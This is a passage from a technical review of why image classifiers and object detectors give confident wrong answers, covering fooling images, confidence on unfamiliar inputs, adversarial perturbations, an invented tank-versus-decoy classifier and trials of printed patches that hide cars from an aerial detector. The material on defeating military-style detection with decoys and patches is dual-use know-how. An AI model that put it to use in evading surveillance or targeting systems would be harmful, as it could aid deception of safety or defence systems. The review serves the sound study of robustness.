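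In the ResNet18 experiments, Gorton and Lewis changed the network's robustness and measured a proxy for superposition. They know of no way to control superposition in a large classifier, so they cannot yet run the reverse experiment to test whether superposition causes fragility in one. Stevinson and colleagues claim only that superposition is sufficient to make a network vulnerable, and they expect it to matter most where a network is short of capacity. Both studies measured changed answers or reconstruction errors rather than confidence, so they do not directly explain wrong answers given with nearly 100% confidence.

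### Deep, narrow networks

Huang and colleagues compared residual networks that needed the same amount of computation but divided it differently between depth and width. They added up the number of blocks of layers and the multipliers that set the number of channels, then varied the share of the total that came from depth. Accuracy under attack rose until this share reached about 70%, then fell quickly. The rise seems to contradict the superposition account. If a narrow layer has to hold as much information as a wide one, its features should overlap more, which should make narrow networks easier to fool.

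The comparison is confounded. All these networks had adversarial training, which reduces superposition in the toy models, so the results may reflect how well each shape responds to that training. The networks were also matched on computation rather than on the number of features they learned, and a deep network might spread its features over more layers and need fewer in each. The superposition account would predict the sharp fall in the narrowest networks, but such networks may also just be hard to train.

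Huang and colleagues also trained 512 networks with the same depth but different widths. Width had no substantial correlation with robustness, and the most robust networks tended to have small width multipliers in the last stage. This result is harder to explain with a simple version of the account, because if extra dimensions alone reduced the overlap, wider networks should have been consistently more robust. The wider networks may have used the extra dimensions to store more features, which can't be ruled out because the number of features in these networks is unknown.

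## Measurements of trained networks on unfamiliar and generated inputs

Researchers can use a computer search to make meaningless patterns that a network assigns to a chosen class with nearly 100% confidence. Yet networks are usually less confident on photographs of unfamiliar things than on photographs of familiar ones, so low confidence works as a rough warning. These findings are compatible because the search uses the network's outputs to shape each image, whereas the unfamiliar photographs come from collections that have nothing to do with the network.

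### Fooling images

In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) hoped to evolve recognisable pictures of each class. They used AlexNet, an early ImageNet network, and a small ReLU network for MNIST digits. Their algorithm stores the highest-scoring image found so far for each class. At each step it copies one of these images, changes the copy at random, and replaces the stored image of any class for which the copy scores higher. The algorithm needs only the network's outputs, not its gradients.

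In one version, every pixel started at a random value and changed independently. On MNIST, each run took fewer than 50 generations to produce images that looked like static but that the network assigned to each of the ten digits with at least 99.99% confidence. On ImageNet, the median confidence across the thousand classes was only 21.59% even after 20,000 generations, although 45 classes had an image with at least 99% confidence.

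In the other version, a small separate network computed each pixel's colour from its position, which produces symmetrical and repeating patterns. The median confidence for ImageNet reached 88.11% after 5,000 generations, about the same as for real photographs. Many of these patterns contained something typical of the class, such as red stitching on white for a baseball or a grid of buttons for a remote control. Removing some of the repeated elements often lowered the confidence slightly. Nguyen and colleagues took this as a sign that networks learn small and medium-sized features rather than the overall shape of an object. That interpretation fits the feature-based accounts but explains the high confidence on static less well.

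The patterns also transferred in part. A second ImageNet network, which differed from the first only in its random start, gave 64% of them the same label. Both networks gave that label with at least 99% confidence in only 6% of cases. AlexNet and GoogLeNet, which have different designs, gave matching labels about a fifth of the time. The search therefore seems to exploit both features that networks share and quirks of the particular network.

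The researchers tried to make a network resist fooling images by adding them to the training set as an extra class. On MNIST, 15 rounds of this retraining did not help. On ImageNet, one round lowered the network's median confidence on newly evolved patterns from 88.1% to 11.7%. But the retrained network also put 45 of 70 recognisable pictures from the same kind of generator into the extra class. It had learned the generator's style, so the retraining may give little protection against images made another way.

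Nguyen and colleagues suggested that classifiers can give unfamiliar images high confidence because they divide the whole input space among their classes. The region for "baseball" can therefore be far larger than the part that real baseball photographs occupy, and an image deep inside that region gets high confidence even if it resembles no photograph. A model that also estimated how common an image is could give such images lower confidence, but the researchers had no suitable model to test.

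In *Generative Cross-Entropy*, Zhan, Zhou and Shen (2026) introduce a training loss that compares an image's softmax output for its class with the outputs that other images in the training batch get for that class. They report better detection of unfamiliar images when labelled data are scarce. The network still doesn't explicitly estimate how common an image is, so this tests the 2014 suggestion only indirectly.

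### Confidence as a warning sign

*A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) measured confidence on images that were not designed to fool the network. The last column shows how often the network gave higher confidence to the familiar image in a random pair of one familiar and one unfamiliar image.

| Training data | Unfamiliar images | Average confidence on them | Pairs ranked correctly |
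|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Photographs of scenes | 72% | 95% |
| CIFAR-10 | Gaussian noise | 77% | 97% |
| CIFAR-100 | Photographs of scenes | 56% | 91% |
| CIFAR-100 | Gaussian noise | 77% | 88% |
| MNIST | Typeface characters | 92% | 85% |
| MNIST | Gaussian noise | 91% | 90% |
| MNIST | Uniform noise | 83% | 99% |

The average confidence of 91% on noise is close to what the maxout network gave in the 2014 noise test. This figure is badly wrong as a probability, but confidence is still useful for ranking images because most real digits score even higher. A noise image ranks below a real digit in 90% of pairs. Part of the contradiction comes from judging confidence in these two different ways. These networks used GELU units, so neither result is specific to ReLU.

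Results from Wan, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *AOE*, confirm that confidence alone is a poor filter for unfamiliar images. The results are for ResNet-18 networks with a confidence threshold that accepts 95% of familiar images. "Similar" unfamiliar images are photographs of other objects from collections like the training set. "Dissimilar" ones come from collections less like it, such as textures and, for the two CIFAR networks, digits.

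| Training data | Unfamiliar images | Pairs ranked correctly | Unfamiliar images accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Similar | 88.0% | 48.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | Dissimilar | 90.7% | 31.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | Similar | 80.3% | 54.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | Dissimilar | 77.8% | 58.7% |
| ImageNet, 200 classes | Similar | 83.3% | 54.8% |
| ImageNet, 200 classes | Dissimilar | 90.1% | 35.4% |

Between a third and three fifths of the unfamiliar images pass the filter, which is broadly consistent with the 2025 tests by Li, Lu and colleagues. Wan and colleagues also trained networks to be less confident on a large, varied set of unfamiliar photographs. This training cut the share of similar images accepted from 48% to 17% for CIFAR-10, but only from 55% to 51% for the ImageNet classes.

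### Weak features and unusual combinations

Confidence drops on unfamiliar images even though ordinary training does not optimize for this. Pearce and colleagues attribute the drop to two side effects of training. The later layers learn to respond to patterns that separate the training classes and to filter out everything else. An unfamiliar image usually contains few of these patterns, so it produces weak activations and a small feature norm. The patterns it does contain rarely occur in a familiar combination, so the activation vector does not point in the same direction as any class's weight vector.

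The other side effect concerns those weight vectors. In trained networks, they have similar lengths and spread out almost evenly, which leaves wide gaps between them where no class has a large lead. If the weight vectors have length 1 and all the losing classes are equally far behind, the confidence for K classes is

1 / (1 + (K − 1) × exp(−r × (c + 1/(K − 1)))),

where r is the feature norm and c is the cosine of the angle between the activation vector and the nearest class vector. For ten classes, this gives the following values.

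| Feature norm | Cosine | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.95 | 99.98% |
| 5 | 0.95 | 95.7% |
| 10 | 0.5 | 98.0% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 70.2% |
| 20 | 0.5 | 99.996% |

Weaker activations and a poorer match each lower the confidence a little, and together they lower it a lot. In the last row, very strong activations more than make up for a poor match. A search could produce such strong activations by repeating one feature many times, as in the patterned fooling images, but Nguyen and colleagues did not measure feature norms.

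Pearce and colleagues tested the role of the weight vectors by fixing them in different arrangements and training the rest of a small network. They also trained a version that learned its own arrangement. All versions classified about 99.5% of the test digits correctly, but only those with evenly spread or learned weight vectors separated digits from pictures of clothing well. Because the researchers varied the arrangement themselves, this is good evidence that it affects confidence on unfamiliar images, at least in a small network with three classes.

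They also ran 2²⁷ (about 134 million) random images through a network that classifies black-and-white digits of 9 by 9 pixels. The images that received the highest confidence were noisy but showed traces of digits. High confidence on a random image therefore tends to go with features of the class. But the sample covered only one in 18 quadrillion of the possible images, and a directed search can find images that random sampling would almost never find.

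### Overlap or extrapolation

An unfamiliar image can get high confidence in two ways. In extrapolation, its activations lie farther out than those of real images, where softmax confidence is even higher. In overlap, its activations match those of a familiar image. To estimate how much each contributes, Pearce and colleagues computed two uncertainty scores from the same activations. One measured how evenly the softmax outputs were spread, and the other estimated how common such activations were among the training images. Activations far outside the training data get high uncertainty only on the second score, while overlapping ones get low uncertainty on both.

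The softmax score ranked 88.4% of pairs correctly and the density score 92.6%, averaged over five training sets. The researchers attribute the 4.2-point difference mainly to extrapolation, and the remaining 7.4 points between the density score and 100% to overlap.

| Training data | Points lost to extrapolation | Points lost to overlap |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 3.2 | 0.5 |
| Fashion MNIST (pictures of clothing) | 9.7 | 1.5 |
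| SVHN | 2.3 | 6.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3.6 | 10.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | 2.0 | 17.5 |

Extrapolation matters more than overlap for the two greyscale collections, while overlap matters more for the three colour ones. Low-dimensional illustrations, in which confidence grows steadily with distance from the data, are therefore a poor guide to how networks behave on photographs. However, the first column also includes familiar images that are ambiguous and deserve low confidence. The second includes every image that the density estimate missed for any reason, so a better estimate might reduce its figures.

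In networks pre-trained on ImageNet and then trained on a new task, the density score was almost perfect. Pearce and colleagues conclude that such pre-training largely removes the overlap. But they tested these networks on different collections, including satellite images, pets and flowers, which may be easier to tell apart. They also did not test adversarial inputs.

### Drift towards the class averages

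Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, studied how networks behave as inputs become less like the training data. They used eight datasets, mostly of images, and compared the training data with altered or unusual versions, such as noisy photographs and sketches. They measured how different the new inputs were by how easily a separate classifier could learn to tell them from the training data.

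On average, stranger inputs moved a network's predictions closer to the best guess it could make without seeing the input. For a classifier, this guess is each class's share of the training data, so with ten equally common classes it is 10% each. The trend held for convolutional networks and transformers, and for three different training losses. Kang and colleagues explain it in four steps:

1. Each trained layer responds mainly to a few directions in the space of its inputs, and the activations of familiar images lie largely along them.
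2. The activations of an unfamiliar image lie less along those directions, so more of the signal is lost when the layer applies its weights.
3. The losses build up from layer to layer, and the feature norm shrinks.
4. The constants that each layer adds do not depend on the image, so they increasingly determine the output. On their own, they produce roughly the class averages.

Suppose a signal of strength 10 passes through three layers, and the strength that remains is the gap between the highest logit and nine other logits that are all equal. If each layer passes on 90% of the signal, the gap is 7.3 and the softmax confidence is 99.4%. If each layer passes on half, the gap is 1.25 and the confidence is 28%.

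The researchers observed these steps in networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10, with and without normalisation layers. They also proved part of the explanation for deep ReLU networks. Training tends towards weights that respond to nearly a single direction in each layer, so any input whose activations have little component in that direction produces a small output. The researchers observed, but did not prove, that unfamiliar images have such activations. The proof covers inputs of limited length, so it does not conflict with the theorem on scaled-up inputs.

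Small perturbations were an exception. When the researchers applied the fast gradient sign method to MNIST digits, the activations in every layer became stronger than those of ordinary digits, and the predictions moved away from the class averages. A likely reason is that the attack pushes the activations towards the directions the weights respond to.

Another exception, this time without an attacker, was a network that estimates age from photographs of faces. Its estimates drifted towards the average age when the photographs were blurred, but it estimated higher ages when they contained random specks. Kang and colleagues suggest that it had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles. If so, strangeness alone does not lower a network's confidence, which depends on whether the image contains the features the network uses.

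An ordinary classifier has to output a class even when the drift occurs. Kang and colleagues therefore trained a network to predict the reward for each possible answer, with +1 for the right class, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. With ten classes, always giving the same class earns −3.5 on average, so a network whose predictions drift towards the average rewards will abstain. The network abstained more often as photographs became noisier, while an ordinary classifier never abstained.

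### The set of images with over 90% confidence

The studies of drift report average confidence on chosen collections of inputs. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) instead studied the set of all possible images that a network assigns to a given class with more than 90% confidence. They call this set the class's perceptual manifold.

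The sampling procedure starts from an image of uniform random noise and repeatedly adjusts the pixels along the gradient that raises the probability of the chosen class. After each step it clips the pixel values to the valid range, and it stops as soon as the confidence exceeds 90%. For ordinary networks, the resulting images still look like noise.

They estimate the dimension of the set in two ways. The participation ratio uses the variances λ of the samples along perpendicular directions and equals

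(sum of all λ)² / (sum of all λ²).

Equal variances in three directions give an estimated dimension of 3, while variances of 1, 0.1 and 0.1 give 1.4. The other method compares each sample's distances to its two nearest neighbours. These distances become more similar as the dimension grows. This method underestimates the dimension when there are too few samples, so its results for the confident images are lower bounds.

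| Network | Values per image | Participation ratio, confident images | Participation ratio, real images | Neighbour estimate, confident images | Neighbour estimate, real images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 classifier | 3,072 | about 3,060 | about 10 | at least 500 | about 20 |
| CLIP, small images of cats | 3,072 | 2,650 | 10 | at least 412 | 21 |
| CLIP, full-size images | 150,528 | over 135,000 | about 20 | at least 3,450 | about 45 |
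| ImageNet ResNet-50 | 150,528 | over 130,000 | about 20 | – | – |

For the ResNet-50, the threshold was 80%. CLIP matches images with text, so the researchers used its similarity score instead of a softmax output. They required a score of 0.6, although real photographs typically score only about 0.3 with a simple description and noise scores about 0.25. The dimension was still high, so it does not depend on a softmax or a fixed list of classes. It was just as high for a meaningless string of letters as for "a photo of a bedroom".

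Confidence changes continuously with the pixels, so an image with 95% confidence stays above 90% after a tiny change in any direction. For any such classifier, the set of images above 90% confidence therefore has all 3,072 dimensions in the strict mathematical sense, and the estimates describe how widely the samples spread. The samples start as uniform noise, which varies equally in every direction, so they will keep that spread if a short path is enough to reach 90%.

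This seems to be what happened in ordinary networks. Uniform noise has a variance of 0.083 in each direction, and Salvatore and colleagues report variances of around 0.1 for ordinary networks. The figure of 3,060 is therefore mainly evidence that almost any noise image has, for each class, a nearby image that the network assigns to that class with high confidence. Starting from real photographs gave slightly shorter distances, so photographs have such images nearby too.

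### Rare but nearby

The set can be close to every image without filling most of the input space. In high dimensions, a small set can be close to nearly every point, as with the rare errors on the 500-dimensional sphere. The sets for different classes never overlap, because two classes cannot both have more than 90% confidence on the same input, so the ten sets cannot each fill most of the space.

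The two findings are therefore compatible. An unfamiliar photograph that nobody has adapted to the network usually produces weak activations and tends to get lower confidence. A search follows the few directions to which the network responds and soon reaches an image with high confidence. Hein and colleagues saw both effects in a network they had trained on noise, which had low confidence on ordinary noise but not on noise that an attacker had altered. Detection tests on photograph collections measure how often high-confidence images occur without a search, but give little information about how far an attacker has to search to find one.

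### Dimension and robustness in 18 networks

Salvatore and colleagues argue that networks are fragile because the set of images they classify confidently has a high dimension. In a simplified model, they replace this set with an ellipsoid, a stretched sphere, placed at random in the space of CIFAR-10-sized images. The average squared distance from a random image to the ellipsoid falls from about 500 when the ellipsoid extends in few dimensions to about 50 when it extends in all of them. The average squared distance between two random images is 512.

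The model reproduces the trend, but its distances are larger than those of real attacks. A squared distance of 50 is a distance of 7.1, while the common limit of eight brightness steps per pixel value allows a distance of at most 1.7.

They then examined 18 CIFAR-10 networks, drawing on RobustBench, a public leaderboard of networks trained to resist small perturbations. The leaderboard lists each network's robust accuracy, the share of test images that the network still classifies correctly under the strongest known attacks. One of the 18, a network from 2023, has a robust accuracy of 71.07%. It therefore misclassifies more than a quarter of the images under attack, and stronger attacks could lower its accuracy further.

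Across the 18 networks, higher robust accuracy was associated with a lower dimension and a longer distance from noise to the set. In the most robust networks, the participation ratio was about 250 and the neighbour estimate about 150, still far above the values for real images. Most of their samples also looked like noise. However, the network with 71.07% robust accuracy produced recognisable horses, dogs and deer, and the participation ratios for those three classes were between 80 and 140. A network with 43.21% robust accuracy produced nothing recognisable, and its lowest participation ratio was 1,397. Higher robustness was also associated with lower dimension in the ImageNet networks.

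The correlation does not establish that high dimension causes fragility. The measurements of dimension and distance are not independent, because a short path from noise leaves the samples looking like noise. The fixed 90% threshold is also harder to reach from noise in robust networks, whose average confidence is only 60% to 70% even on test images they classify correctly. Many real images of a class therefore fall outside its 90% set in these networks.

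The dimension at a fixed confidence level cannot determine robustness by itself, because temperature scaling can change the set of confident images without changing any of the network's answers. If one halves all the logits of a ten-class network, an image with 90% confidence and nine equal rivals drops to 50%. The set of confident images shrinks and moves farther from noise, but the true robust accuracy stays the same. None of the 18 networks was trained specifically to lower the dimension. Training networks to do so, while keeping the overall size of the logits constant, would test more directly whether lowering the dimension improves robustness.

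## What each explanation predicts for decoys, patches and small perturbations

Researchers developed these explanations mostly with perturbed photographs, noise and photographs of unfamiliar things, so the table's entries for decoys and patches are inferences from each mechanism. "Unrelated clutter" means scenes and objects that are outside the network's classes and that nobody has adapted to fool it.

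| Explanation | Decoy | Patch | Small perturbation | Unrelated clutter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linearity account | High confidence if it supplies enough heavily weighted patterns; no prediction of which patterns those are | Works if strong local changes outweigh the rest of the image | Works if many tiny changes add up to more than the original log-odds | More confidence the farther the input lies from the boundary between classes |
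| Distant-input theorem | No prediction | No prediction | No prediction | Near-certainty for inputs scaled up without limit; no prediction for ordinary photographs |
| Small-perturbation proofs | No prediction | No prediction | A small change can reverse the answer; a few proofs also cover confidence | No prediction of confidence |
| Non-robust features | Less confidence if its materials lack the fine patterns of the real object | Works if it carries strong features of another class | Works by reversing fine patterns; also fools networks that learned the same patterns | Low confidence, unless the scene happens to contain features of a class |
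| Superposition | No prediction if it shows the real object's features | Can raise a class's logit without resembling that class | Pushes many unrelated features slightly; their overlaps decide which logits change | Odd combinations of features can give false readings; no prediction of how often |

The distant-input theorem does not cover decoys, patches or small perturbations, because their pixel values stay in the normal range. The small-perturbation proofs do not cover patches either, because patches are too large and are confined to one area. If a typical pixel value is 0.5, a patch that changes 5% of the values by 0.5 each has a Euclidean norm 22% as large as the whole image's. The proofs show that much smaller perturbations exist, but not that any of them fits into one corner of the picture.

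### A tank, a decoy and a missing cue

An invented classifier shows how a decoy can get nearly the same confidence as the real object. It combines a visible and a thermal image, and its log-odds of "tank" over "truck" are

4 × outline + 3 × tracks + 2 × heat,

where each cue runs from 0 to 1.

- A real tank, with cues of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9, has log-odds of 7.8 and gets 99.96%.
- A cold inflatable tank, with cues of 1.0, 0.7 and 0, has log-odds of 6.1 and gets 99.8%.
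- An object with 0.1 of each cue has log-odds of 0.9 and gets 71%.
- An object with none of the cues has log-odds of 0 and gets 50%.

The inflatable gives off no heat, yet its confidence is only about 0.2 percentage points lower. A missing cue barely lowers confidence when the other cues are strong enough on their own, but heat matters much more when they are weak. For a half-hidden tank with an outline of 0.2 and tracks of 0.1, a heat cue of 0.9 raises the confidence from 75% to 95%.

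The log-odds show the difference more clearly than the confidence does, but no threshold on them can separate the inflatable from a real tank in poor light. That tank, with cues of 0.7, 0.7 and 0.6, also has log-odds of 6.1, and the sum does not record which cue was weak. A rule that rejects every cold object would catch the inflatable, but it would also reject a real tank whose engine has been off all night.

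Dietterich and Guyer (2022), in *The Familiarity Hypothesis*, proposed that real networks have a similar limitation. They hypothesized that unfamiliar objects produce low logits mainly because they lack familiar features, not because the network detects anything new. To test this, they trained a classifier on eight kinds of object and blurred the object in each familiar test image. The last-layer features that changed were those that respond to the object rather than the background.

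They then compared these features in familiar and unfamiliar images. In the unfamiliar image with the lowest score, weak responses from features that normally signal the object lowered the highest logit by 6.2. Features that normally respond little when the object is present lowered it by another 1.1, and all the other object-related features lowered it by less than 0.2. Across 857 unfamiliar images, the features that signal an object's presence accounted for nearly all the variation in the score. The blurring left the objects' edges in place, so the test may have missed features that respond only to an outline.

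In the unfamiliar images with the highest scores, the same features were more active than in an average familiar image, which is what a decoy maker wants. *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition* (2024) calls this the "familiarity trap", in which new categories that closely resemble the trained ones tend to get confident wrong answers.

Hiding a real object lowers the network's confidence. In the invented example, a tank almost entirely behind a wall has cues of 0.1, 0 and 0.3 and gets 73%. An inflatable in the open gets far more. Dietterich and Guyer used their blurred images as an extreme case of hidden objects. In random pairs of one familiar and one unfamiliar image, the familiar one had the higher score 67% of the time. When they blurred the familiar objects, this fell to 54%, barely better than guessing.

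An inflatable also has features that a real tank lacks, such as seams, ropes and an air pump. If seams never helped to tell tanks from trucks, training may leave their weight at about zero, in which case the log-odds stay at 6.1 however visible the seams are. Dietterich and Guyer predict that a classifier will also miss an unfamiliar object next to a familiar one, because the familiar object keeps the highest logit high. By the same reasoning, an odd pattern on a truck's roof should not lower the confidence merely by being odd.

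Some detection methods are designed to recover this lost information. In *COSTARR*, Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues (2025) argue that small weights suppress features that would help to recognise unfamiliar objects. Their method therefore uses the features before and after the network applies its weights, and outperformed earlier methods on several architectures. *Don't Miss Out on Novelty* (2023) instead scores the part of an image that the learned features cannot capture, which reduced the number of missed anomalies. Either method could in principle respond to the seams.

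### Observations that would separate the explanations

One test is to strengthen a cue gradually and record the log-odds rather than the confidence, which flattens near 100% whatever the mechanism. If the linearity account is right, the log-odds should follow a nearly straight line. Superposition can produce a different shape. Gorton and Lewis point out that a network can learn negative constants that suppress weak interference between features. With a constant of −0.3, three interfering features contributing 0.08 each have no effect, but ten of them produce a false reading of 0.5. A flat stretch followed by a rise would therefore fit superposition, although any ReLU unit with a negative constant can produce the same bend.

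Another test is whether an input that fools one network also fools separately trained networks. A decoy should fool most networks that have learned what tanks normally look like. A perturbation should transfer if the networks share a linear component or the same non-robust features. Under the superposition account, it should transfer only if the networks also arrange their features in similar ways.

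Goodfellow and colleagues perturbed digits to fool one of twelve maxout networks, and the twelve networks' averaged answer was wrong on 87.9% of those digits. But the perturbations changed each pixel by a quarter of the brightness range, and Crawford and colleagues found many more network-specific flaws among the smallest successful perturbations. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) reports that perturbations made with adversarially trained networks transfer more widely than those made with ordinary ones, and attributes this to the more general features that adversarially trained networks use.

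A failure to transfer is harder to interpret because the network that resists the perturbation may simply differ from the one used to create it. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) found that success depended heavily on the particular pair of networks. A shared architecture mattered more for one attack, while shared pre-training and training data mattered more for another. A fair test therefore needs several source networks with different designs and data.

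Cropping and rotating an input tests for network-specific flaws, which rarely survive these changes. Crawford and colleagues found that these flaws lie in narrow dips of the loss, which helps explain why a slight shift can undo them. The test works only if the network's training included similar crops and rotations, and the result depends on their strength. It also does not distinguish a non-robust feature from the outline of a decoy, since both should survive.

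Varying the input dimension would help separate the linearity account from the feature-based ones. Enlarging a photograph adds pixels but no detail, whereas a better camera adds both. In the simplest version of the linearity account, either change should make perturbations more effective. If non-robust features are the cause, only the extra detail should matter, because it can contain new patterns that predict the class. Tanay and Griffin's enlarged digits were no easier to fool, which counts against the simplest linear version. Superposition depends on how many features a layer stores per dimension, so to test it, one would change the width of the hidden layers while keeping the number of learned features fixed. Enlarging a photograph of a decoy should make little difference in any of these accounts, but a better camera might reveal details, such as seams, that distinguish the decoy from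 the real object.

The feature norm should help to identify clutter but not decoys. Kang and colleagues found that activations generally shrink for unfamiliar inputs but grow for perturbed digits. In a network trained on six CIFAR-10 classes, Dietterich and Guyer found about ten strongly active features in an average familiar image but only six in an unfamiliar one. In the invented example, the norm of the list of cues is 1.50 for the real tank, 1.22 for the inflatable and 0.17 for the object with faint traces of each cue. The real tank in poor light has a norm of 1.16, less than the inflatable's. Among confident errors on unfamiliar images, an unusually large norm would suggest extrapolation beyond the training data, while a normal norm would suggest that the image shares features with a known class.

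Remedies also test the explanations, because each remedy should work best against the failure whose cause it removes. When Hein and colleagues trained a digit classifier with ACET, the stronger of their two noise-training methods, average confidence fell from 49% to 10% on greyscale photographs and from 65% to 24% on pictures of clothing, but only from 82% to 75% on handwritten letters. ACET helped least with the images most like the training data, so it would probably do little against a good decoy.

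Crawford and colleagues also used photographs of house numbers to compare their remedies for perturbations. The shortest perturbation that altered shared features averaged 0.65 in length with ordinary training, 0.59 with sharpness-aware minimisation and 1.03 with adversarial training. As on CIFAR-10, only adversarial training made those features more robust.

Training on more varied classes may be a better remedy for decoys. Dietterich and Guyer trained networks on ten CIFAR-100 classes and tested whether the highest logit could separate images of those classes from images of ten unfamiliar ones. Given one image of each kind, the highest logit was larger for the familiar image 76% of the time. When they added 80 other classes to the training, the figure rose to 89%, even though the score still used only the ten original logits. The extra classes apparently made the networks learn more specific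 features. For decoys, the equivalent would be to include inflatables, mock-ups and similar objects in the training data as classes of their own.

### Why a decoy is a different failure from a perturbation

A small perturbation changes the network's answer even though the object is the same, while a decoy is a different object that gets the same answer. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) similarly distinguishes excessive sensitivity, where a network responds to changes that do not matter, from excessive invariance, where it fails to respond to changes that do.

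Adding a fourth cue to the invented classifier shows why fixing one failure can leave the other in place. Suppose the log-odds also include 200 × grain, where grain is a fine texture that people cannot see. Grain averages 0.01 on tanks and −0.01 on trucks, so the real tank's log-odds rise from 7.8 to 9.8. An attacker who can lower every cue by 0.08 reduces the log-odds to −6.9, almost entirely through the change in grain, and the classifier answers "truck" with 99.9% confidence.

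Adversarial training greatly reduces the weight on non-robust features such as grain. If it removes the weight on grain and leaves the others unchanged, the attack lowers the log-odds only from 7.8 to 7.1, and the answer remains "tank".

The inflatable still gets 99.8%, because after training the classifier still relies on the outline and the tracks, which the decoy copies. Training could even raise the decoy's score, since the original classifier would have given it only 89% if its cloth had a grain of −0.02. Unlike the training, a rule that rejects cold objects stops the inflatable, but it misses the perturbed tank, which is still warm and still passes for a truck.

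*Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019) makes the general point that a linear classifier's sensitivity and invariance can vary independently. Sensitivity depends on the direction of input space that the classifier stretches most, and invariance depends on the directions that it stretches least or ignores completely. The invented classifier multiplies grain by 200 and seams by 0, so reducing the multiplier for grain would not make it respond to seams.

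Tramèr and colleagues found that making a network less sensitive can make it too invariant. They altered MNIST digits, within a fixed limit per pixel, so that people would read them as different digits, and asked 40 people to label the results. With a limit of 0.4 of the brightness range, an ordinary network gave the new label for 51% of the digits that people did read differently. Five networks designed to resist perturbations gave it for only 8% to 27%, although three of them had defences meant for smaller changes or changes of another kind.

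The clearest case was a network whose designers had proved that it gives at least 87% of the test digits their original label under any change of up to 0.4 per pixel. One of the researchers altered 50 digits by hand within this limit, and the network's labels matched people's only 12% of the time. The proof is valid, but it guarantees that the label stays the same even when the change has turned one digit into another.

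Tramèr and colleagues attribute this to features that are too robust. For example, the number of bright pixels in an MNIST image helps to predict whether it shows an 8, and small changes hardly affect that number, but it does not make a digit an 8. A tank's outline is a similar feature if the training data contain no decoys. It predicts the class well and is hard to disturb, but an object can have the outline without being a tank. Training on slightly rotated and shifted digits made the robust networks agree more with people, though those trained against large perturbations still did worse than the ordinary network.

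These results do not show that adversarially trained networks are easier to fool with inflatable decoys. The experiments used only handwritten digits, the one image task for which strongly robust networks existed at the time. People could also see that the digits had changed, whereas a good decoy may fool them too. If nothing in a photograph distinguishes the decoy from a tank, no change to the network can recover the right answer, and only another viewpoint or sensor can help. A perturbed photograph still contains the evidence for the right class, so people still classify it correctly.

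## Trials with physical decoys, patches and camouflage

To fool a network outdoors, a pattern computed for one digital image must still work after it is printed, in daylight and when filmed by a moving camera. Many published trials use object detectors rather than classifiers, and a detector can fail by reporting nothing. Missing a tank is a different error from labelling it "truck" with 99% confidence, so the trials do not all test the same prediction.

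### How detectors differ from classifiers

An object detector draws a box around each object it finds in an image and labels the box, whereas a classifier labels the whole image. Most of any image contains nothing of interest, so a detector needs a way to reject boxes.

Some detectors, such as Faster R-CNN, apply a softmax to each candidate box and include an extra class for background. Suppose a box has logits of 5 for car, 1 for truck and 2 for background, so car gets a probability of 94%. If a patch lowers the car logit to 0, background gets 67% and the detector reports nothing. A classifier with the same car and truck logits but no background class would output "truck" with 73% confidence.

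Other detectors, such as YOLOv3, give each box an objectness score, which estimates whether the box contains any object, and a separate yes-or-no score for each class. The class scores do not have to sum to one. The detector reports a box only if its score exceeds a threshold, often 0.5.

Neither design helps much against decoys. A background class is trained on ordinary scenery, so it has the same weakness as the "anything else" class that failed on hamsters and mice. An inflatable tank looks more like a tank than like grass. A high objectness score for the decoy would be correct, since the box does contain an object.

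Studies of detectors usually report mean average precision (mAP), which combines the share of objects the detector finds with the share of its detections that are correct, averaged over the classes. A perfect detector scores 100. Confidence affects mAP only through the ranking of detections, so a detector can score low whether it was unsure or confidently wrong.

### What distance, angle and printing do to a pattern

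Lighting, distance and the camera are among the conditions that weaken attacks on real objects, according to *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems* (Guesmi, Hanif and colleagues, 2023), a survey of 94 attacks. *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector* (Du, Chen and colleagues, 2021) cites two early tests. Kurakin and colleagues found that their attack became less effective when they printed the perturbed images and photographed them with a phone. Lu and colleagues confirmed this loss of effectiveness at different angles and distances.

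Distance blurs fine detail. Suppose each camera pixel covers a 10 cm square of a truck's roof, and the roof is covered in random black and white squares 1 cm wide. Each pixel averages 100 squares, so the typical contrast between pixels is a tenth of the contrast between squares. Squares 50 cm wide cover 25 pixels each and keep nearly all their contrast.

A slight shift can weaken the pattern as much as blur does. In the linear example with 10,000 pixels, moving the pattern sideways by one pixel pairs the changes with the wrong weights. If neighbouring weights have unrelated signs, the shifted pattern works no better than random noise.

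Printing and lighting errors also change pixels much more than a small perturbation does. Du and colleagues allowed for brightness changes of up to a tenth of the range, or about 25 levels, while a sign step may change each pixel by only one or two.

A patch loses less of its effect because it can use the full range of brightness over many neighbouring pixels. A patch that works outdoors probably exploits features that similar networks share, because it has to work from many positions, and the network-specific flaws that Crawford and colleagues studied rarely survived even cropping and small rotations.

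Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, digitally pasted strips around cars in overhead photographs and simulated changes in size, angle and weather. Strips with unrestricted fine detail lowered the detector's objectness scores by 33% on average, smoother ones by up to 81%, and nearly uniform ones by 47%.

### Printed patches on and around cars

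Du and colleagues tested printed patches on three real cars. They filmed from a tenth-floor balcony about 40 metres above a street and from a drone 60 metres above a car park. They used a YOLOv3 detector that they had fine-tuned to find cars in overhead images. They recorded 5,783 frames with patches and 1,568 without.

| Place | Car | Position of patch | Objectness, as a share of the unpatched score |
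|---|---|---|---|
| Street | Grey | Roof | 25% to 34% |
| Street | White | Roof | 20% to 29% |
| Street | Grey | Ground around the car | 43% |
| Street | White | Ground around the car | 75% |
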